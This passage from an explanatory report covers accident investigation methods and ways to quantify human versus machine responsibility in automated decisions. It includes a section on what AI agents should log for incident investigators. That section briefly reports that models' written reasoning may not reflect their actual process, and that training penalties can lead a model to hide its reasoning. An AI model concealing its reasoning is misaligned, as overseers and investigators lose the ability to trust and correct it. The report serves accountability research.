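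Rasmussen had already drawn a related diagram of the 1987 Zeebrugge disaster, in which a British ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company had allowed too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Other managers had moved the ferry to a port with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure, which changed how they docked and left. Each decision saved money or effort for the people who made it, but none of them could easily see what the others were doing.

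An AcciMap of the berth incident would show, in its top row, a transport ministry that ranks ports by average waiting time. Below the ministry, it would show the port authority, which bought the tool to improve its ranking, and the shipping line, which penalises masters for missed berths. An arrow would lead from the port authority's decision to buy the tool to the managers' decision on automatic approval, and arrows from several rows would lead to the master's decision to speed up.

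The method's weak point is that the arrows on its maps have no fixed meaning. One arrow may mean that a decision forced the next one, and another that a decision made the next one slightly more likely, so two analysts can draw different maps from the same evidence.

### Testing each link with Why-Because Analysis

Why-Because Analysis, the method behind Ladkin's argument about TCAS, puts each arrow to a test. The analyst starts from the accident and works backwards:

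1. Propose the immediate causes of an event.
2. For each one, ask whether the event would still have happened without it if everything else had stayed as similar as possible. If so, remove it.
3. Ask whether the remaining causes are together enough to explain the event. If not, look for what is missing.
4. Repeat the process for each cause, until the evidence runs out or going further would serve no purpose.

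Ladkin sets out his argument in numbered steps, with the justification beside each, and challenges anyone who rejects the conclusion to identify the step that fails. This makes disagreements easier to settle than with a narrative report.

In the berth case, the new arrival time passes the test as a cause of the higher speed, because the master had been on schedule at 12 knots and had no other reason to speed up. The planner's failure to look at the screen probably does not pass, because planners had accepted 98% of the changes they did look at, and this one would most likely have gone through anyway.

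The test also counts useless facts as causes. If the ship had left its last port ten minutes later, it would have missed the fishing boat, so the departure time was a necessary cause too. Investigators still have to judge which causes would make another accident more likely.

The test can also exclude causes that mattered. Suppose the shipping line had separately ordered the master to arrive by 05:00. Either the order or the tool's message alone would have made him hurry, so neither passes the test, although together they explain why he sped up.

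### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, attention focused on the operators' mistakes rather than the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

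Leveson likewise observes that blame often falls on whoever has the least political power or was closest to the loss. Rasmussen's point about rules helps explain why the blame stays there, since investigators can always find a rule that the operator broke. After the berth incident, the master is the obvious defendant because he was going too fast in fog, and the planner is next because his name is in the log. The managers who turned on automatic approval appear in neither the ship's recordings nor that night's log.

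The person nearest to an accident can still be at fault, as the case of the Helge Ingstad's watch officer shows. The useful distinction is between people who had a realistic chance to act differently and those who had only a formal one. The port's master had a realistic but expensive choice, whereas the planner would be blamed for a change he never saw.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Johnsen and Park define it as people's ability to control a system, including its organisation and technology, well enough to avoid accidents, given the limits of human abilities. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more specific conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

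Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The port's tool fails this condition because fog is a good reason to let a ship arrive later, but information about fog cannot change the schedule.

Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The port probably fails this condition too. The tool's designers do not know that the port has turned on automatic approval, the managers do not know that the tool ignores visibility, and the planner thinks it will call him if anything is wrong.

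Under these conditions, a system can be under meaningful human control without a person approving every action. A tool that slowed ships down in fog, run by managers who understood it, could meet both conditions even while the planner was asleep. Adding a planner who clicks "approve" would not be enough to meet them. The conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. If the port operator wants full berths and a ship's master wants a safe passage, someone has to decide which reasons the tool should follow.

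### Three objections

Investigators know the outcome, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. The official report on the tank overflow said the evidence "should have been sufficient" for the operator to realise that the tank was filling. He could have called up a graph of earlier readings, but he had no reason to, and he was busy with another alarm. Leveson uses safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that was available somewhere and data that a person could observe while doing the job.

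Listing only what each person could observe at the time reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it, because investigators still choose which moments to examine. Examining uneventful days also helps. If 45 of the last 50 ship masters who received an earlier arrival time had also sped up, the port should have expected the master in the incident to do the same.

Analysts also choose where to stop. Leveson advises starting at the bottom and going up a level only when it helps to explain the one below. When an aircraft took off from the wrong runway, for example, analysts traced the pilots' out-of-date airport map to the company that supplied it and to the regulator's procedures for keeping maps current. There is no formula for deciding where to stop, and an inquiry may stop because someone withholds the records, as the Suez Canal Authority did with much of what Panama's investigators needed.

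Stopping an investigation too early seems to be the more common fault. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns of "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that one cause explains everything and that fixing it will prevent a repeat. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), international regulators want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes. Investigators should at least state why they stopped. For questions of control, a sensible place to stop is the last party that could have changed the arrangement. In the berth case, that includes the port's managers.

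One remaining worry is that if the whole system caused an accident, nobody has to answer for it. Leveson invites this worry by rejecting the idea that anyone can be "more to blame" and by holding that no part of a system is more important than another. That rule may help get people to talk to safety investigators, but it goes too far when the aim is to establish who was in control. The managers' setting affected every ship that used the port, not just the one affected by the master's choice. CAST itself supports such comparisons, because it requires analysts to record what each level was responsible for. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted three Skyguide managers, which shows that looking beyond the person at the controls can increase accountability.

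### What AI systems have to record

All of these methods depend on evidence that may no longer exist when an investigation begins. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators would need after an incident involving an AI agent, a program that uses tools such as a web browser or a bank account to carry out tasks. It groups causes into flaws in how developers built the system, the conditions in which it was used, and errors in how it handled the task.

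To tell these apart, investigators need the final answer and the inputs and outputs of every component. They also need the exact version and settings, a history of recent changes, and the state of any tool the agent used, such as the contents of a shopping basket. With these records, they could try to reconstruct the event. Language models often include some randomness, so a rerun that ends differently may prove nothing unless investigators can reproduce the original settings.

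Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can use this text somewhat like an interview, which a warning device could never give them, but it needs the same caution. Ezell and colleagues note that the text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for undesirable reasoning during training can lead it to hide that reasoning.

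Public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this material, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. They could put two driverless-car crashes in the same category even if one car had failed to react to sudden braking and the other had misread a stop sign.

Developers may delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this data for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation needs the data, and store it longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

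The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, a supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

Six months is short for disputes about individual decisions. In the nH Predict case of Frances Walter, a judge ruled more than a year after her insurer stopped paying. The Act also specifies little about what a log must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, and these include the identity of the people who checked the result. A lender could apparently comply without recording what its loan officer saw or for how long.

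UN rules require cars with automated lane-keeping to record the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or is overridden by the driver's steering or braking. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was driving at the moment of a crash.

Similar records for office work would have to include what was on the reviewer's screen, how long they spent on it and what options they had. Employers could use the same data to set time targets that make careful review impossible, so rules that require these records should also limit who can see them and for what purpose.

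## Measuring how much of a decision was the human's

An investigator with logs of a system's recommendations and its users' decisions can count how often the two agreed. This adherence rate is easy to mistake for the machine's share of control. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a more careful calculation, based on how well one can predict the decision from the recommendation.

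### Uncertainty in bits

Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an official refuses half of all applications, an outsider guessing the next decision faces one bit of uncertainty. If the official refuses one in ten, the outsider will usually guess correctly, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. If the official refuses everybody, it is zero. With p as the probability of each possible decision, the formula is:

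H = −Σ p log₂ p

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of causal responsibility as:

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

When the human has the final say, X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(X | Y), printed as H(X/Y) in the paper, is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the recommendation. In the general version, X is the system's final action, and Y includes everything the machine measured, calculated and chose.

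Suppose a system recommends "refuse" in half of all cases, and a reviewer follows it equally often whichever way it points. The reviewer then also refuses half the cases, so H(X) is one bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the reviewer followed it. If the reviewer follows it with probability a:

human share = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

| Adherence rate | Human share |
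|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

When a reviewer follows 70% of recommendations, the recommendations predict the reviewer's decisions poorly, so the human share is still high. A reviewer who always did the opposite of the advice would have a human share of zero, because the advice would still predict every decision.

The same adherence rate can give different human shares. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. The reviewer refuses 95 of those 100 people and 45 of the other 900. Almost a third of the 140 refusals go against the advice, and the human share is 0.49 instead of 0.29. An investigator needs to know how often people departed from each kind of recommendation as well as the overall rate.

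Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. They assumed that the operator and the machine had separate information and that the operator combined all of it perfectly. The human share then depended mainly on which was better at telling targets from harmless objects. When the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, was more than twice the operator's, the human share fell below 20%. When both were equally good, it was 40% to 60%. When both were equally poor, it was 60% to 80%, because the operator had little reason to rely on a poor machine.

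The model leaves out time, so it gives the operator the same share of the decision whether the weapon needs approval to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. This omission is serious for a system like Patriot, whose two modes differ only when the operator does nothing in the time available.

### Two reviewers with the same score

The measure's main weakness is that it counts all agreement as the machine's contribution. Suppose one reviewer copies the system's advice 95% of the time without reading the files, while another reads every file, ignores the advice and happens to reach the same answer 95% of the time. Both would get a human share of 0.29.

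Douer and Meyer call this quantity the human's "unique" share, which is the right thing to measure for some purposes. A manager who wants to know how many past decisions would have been different without a reviewer gets the same answer for both reviewers. But only the second reviewer would notice if the system started making mistakes. The managers of the hypothetical port overlooked this when they turned on automatic approval.

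The remedy is to change the advice while keeping the case the same. The table uses 100 files that the system marked "refuse". Each reviewer sees the files with that mark, then sees them again, after forgetting them, marked "grant".

| | Copier | Independent reader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when the files say "refuse" | 95 | 95 |
| Refusals when the files say "grant" | 5 | 95 |
| Difference made by the advice | 90 | 0 |

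The entropy measure also works properly when the advice doesn't depend on the case. If the office assigned "refuse" and "grant" at random across all its files, the copier's share would stay at 0.29, but the independent reader's would rise to 1.

People remember files, so an office would usually give the two versions to different reviewers chosen at random. It should use closed cases, since false advice on a live application could harm someone. The advice also has to be believable. A reviewer who sees "grant" on a hopeless application may stop trusting the system, and the test will then underestimate the system's usual influence. Using borderline files avoids most of this problem.

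A simpler method is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the advice. This separates people who already agreed from those who changed their minds. However, reviewers who have committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than they would if they had seen the recommendation first, as they do in most office software.

### Do reviewers correct wrong advice?

Researchers still commonly use agreement rates. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. It also reports how accurate their decisions were, which helps because agreeing with wrong advice is better evidence of bias than agreeing with correct advice.

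Recording a person's answer before they receive advice gives a clearer measure of how much of the decision was theirs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misjudging the advice than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

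West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decision-making, which may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy may already differ from others their age. The cadets also answered a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how a Patriot crew would act with one minute to decide and a missile apparently heading towards them.

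*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are less likely to disagree with an AI system when disagreeing takes more work, as it often did in the real cases. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who also had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong figures. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the extra work explains the difference. The justification rule put the same pressure on the benefits clerk.

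Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect. If an employer makes disagreement laborious, paying people to be careful may therefore not make up for it. Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance, with sceptics finding more of the errors. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so making someone more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

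Results from online volunteers may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks from their own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

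Experts at work can also face pressures that these experiments leave out. NaviHealth's staff reportedly risked discipline if they strayed too far from the computer's predictions. Neither the cadets nor the people checking emissions figures faced that risk when they disagreed with a computer.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The ResQu calculation for the weapon describes a perfectly rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with this ideal in an experiment where 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. Students saw a red or green square showing a classification system's output before they accepted or rejected the item.

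Half of the students saw rectangles whose lengths overlapped heavily, which made them less accurate inspectors. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. They judged 100 items with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

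The researchers calculated the human's share of the decision for an ideal inspector and measured it from the students' actual choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
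| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap was among the less accurate students who had the accurate system. They should have followed it almost all the time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square, so a larger human share of a decision does not always improve it.

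The students felt more responsible when their measured share of the decision was larger. But a score of 2.5 on a seven-point scale cannot be converted into a percentage, so the experiment does not show whether they felt more or less responsible than they were. Their sense of responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two equally sensitive systems. One was extremely cautious, catching 99.6% of defective items but also flagging 65% of good ones. With this system, the ideal human share was 73% and the students' measured share was 85%. With the other system, whose priorities matched the students' own, the shares were 12% and 43%. An adviser can therefore lose influence by raising too many alarms, as the runway warning at Haneda apparently did.

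Across both experiments, the correlation between the calculated and measured shares was 0.98, but it comes from only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when one set of figures is consistently above the other. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and so has much less chance to learn when to trust a score.

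(The formula printed in this paper contains a mistake. To obtain H(X | Y), the entropy of Y has to be subtracted from the joint entropy of X and Y, but the paper subtracts the entropy of X. The 2018 paper has it right.)

### A dairy where obeying was the best policy

Other people may judge responsibility very differently from the person who made the decision. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and indicates that a full tank is empty. There are about 3,900 correct alerts for each false one.

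Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750. Since false alerts are so rare, the cheapest policy is to act on every alert, even when the operator suspects a mistake. Under that policy the sensor completely determines what the operator does, so the calculated human share is zero.

The researchers gave five employees a hypothetical story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. Among the five, the control-room operator thought the person in the story had little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, quality manager and finance chief considered him fully responsible. In another story, the operator did check the tank, found that the alert was correct and delayed production by 15 minutes. Three of the five still held him responsible for the loss. Five people are far too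 few to establish a general pattern, but their answers show how an operator could be blamed for either choice.

But the managers had a point about the first accident. The supervisor had filled that tank about half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the alert, and the operator could have called the supervisor to ask. The calculation shows that obeying was the best general policy for an operator with average knowledge of the tanks, but not that it was right on that occasion.

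### Three measures for past events

Douer and Meyer (2023) addressed this problem in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* with three retrospective measures. The first is the original share, calculated from the records of many past decisions. It assumes that the people and the system behaved consistently throughout, so an investigator should leave out any period when staff were still learning or the software changed.

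Entropy cannot be calculated from a single event, because one recommendation and one decision do not show how often each would have occurred. For single events, the second measure therefore estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares three estimates of a probability, such as the probability that a warning is genuine. One uses only the machine's information (M), one uses only the human's own observations (O), and one combines the two correctly (C).

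human share of information = D(C, M) / (D(C, M) + D(C, O))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the human had no information except the machine's output, C equals M and the share is zero.

The third measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

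The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to zero.

In the researchers' example, one case in five is genuine and a system issues a warning. On the system's information alone, the chance that the warning is genuine is 72%. The human's own observation points strongly the other way and, taken alone, puts the chance at 1%. Correctly combined, the two give 8%. The distances are 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the human's, so the human's share of the information is:

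0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%

The human supplies most of the information and dismisses the warning, which turns out to be genuine. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed case loses 20. Dismissing the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it, so the decision scores 1 for reasonableness and the bad result is due to luck.

The reasonableness score is flawed because it depends on the units in which the payoffs are measured. With the payoffs as given, acting on the warning scores almost zero. Dividing every payoff by 100 would not change the situation, but it would shrink the gap between the two actions from 16 to 0.16 and raise the score for acting on the warning to 0.85. An investigator can rely on which action was better, but should not read much into the exact score.

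Both single-event measures also require facts that are often missing. For example, investigators would need to know how often the runway warning at Haneda was false before they could judge whether the controllers were reasonable to disregard it.

### Counting what else would have had to change

A different approach needs no probabilities. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from what actually happened and ask how close one party came to being decisive:

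degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action alone made the difference. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. A party whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

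Suppose a tank has two safeguards against overflowing, an automatic valve and one that an operator closes by hand. Both stay open, and the tank overflows.

- **One pipe:** If both valves are on the same pipe, closing either would have stopped the flow. Each failure was decisive, so the operator and the automatic valve both have a degree of 1.
- **Two pipes:** If each valve is on a separate pipe, and either pipe alone can overfill the tank, closing one valve would not have helped. The other would have had to close first, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

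The degrees for one pipe add up to 2. They are not shares of a fixed total, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities either.

The second arrangement shows how this method fills a gap in Why-Because Analysis, whose test excluded both the tool's message and the shipping line's separate order in the berth incident. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

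The number k leaves out whether a person could have known what to do, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten, in which only one marksman's shot kills and nobody knows whose. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An operator whose panel consistently showed the valve as closed would have almost no blame in this sense, even if closing it by hand would have prevented the overflow. A court may take a different view of what the operator ought to have known.

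Douer and Meyer think this kind of measure has little use in designing systems, because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. After an accident, investigators usually know both, so the objection matters less, but it is harder for them to establish how the actions were connected.

### From an average to one incident

A high adherence rate cannot show that advice caused a particular decision, but an experiment that varies the advice can put bounds on the probability that it did. Suppose a third reviewer refuses 95 of 100 similar files when advised to refuse them, and 60 when advised to grant them. At least 35 of the 95 refusals must have depended on the advice. At most 40 did, because the reviewer granted only 40 files when advised to grant them. The probability that the advice made the difference in any one of the 95 refusals is therefore between 35/95 and 40/95, or 37% to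 42%. For the copier, the same calculation gives 95% to 100%.

Such figures could matter in a civil court, which generally asks whether something is more likely than not. The copier's figure is well above 50% and the third reviewer's is below it. But both are averages over similar files, and the disputed file may have been unusual. The reviewer may have spent an hour on it, or may have approved everything that afternoon while covering for a sick colleague. Screen records and interviews are better evidence of this than any average.

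Safety investigations aim to prevent the next accident, so the average effect of advice across many decisions may be more useful than its effect in a single case. If reversing the advice reverses nearly every decision, human review offers little protection against a faulty system, whoever is on duty.

These calculations also divide a decision only between the reviewer and the machine, leaving out the managers who set the time limits and penalties. A human share of 0.08 could mean that the reviewers trust an excellent system or that they fear the consequences of disagreeing with it. To tell these apart and measure the managers' influence, the benefits office could drop its justification rule for a randomly chosen group of clerks and compare how often they and the other clerks reject the same wrong advice.
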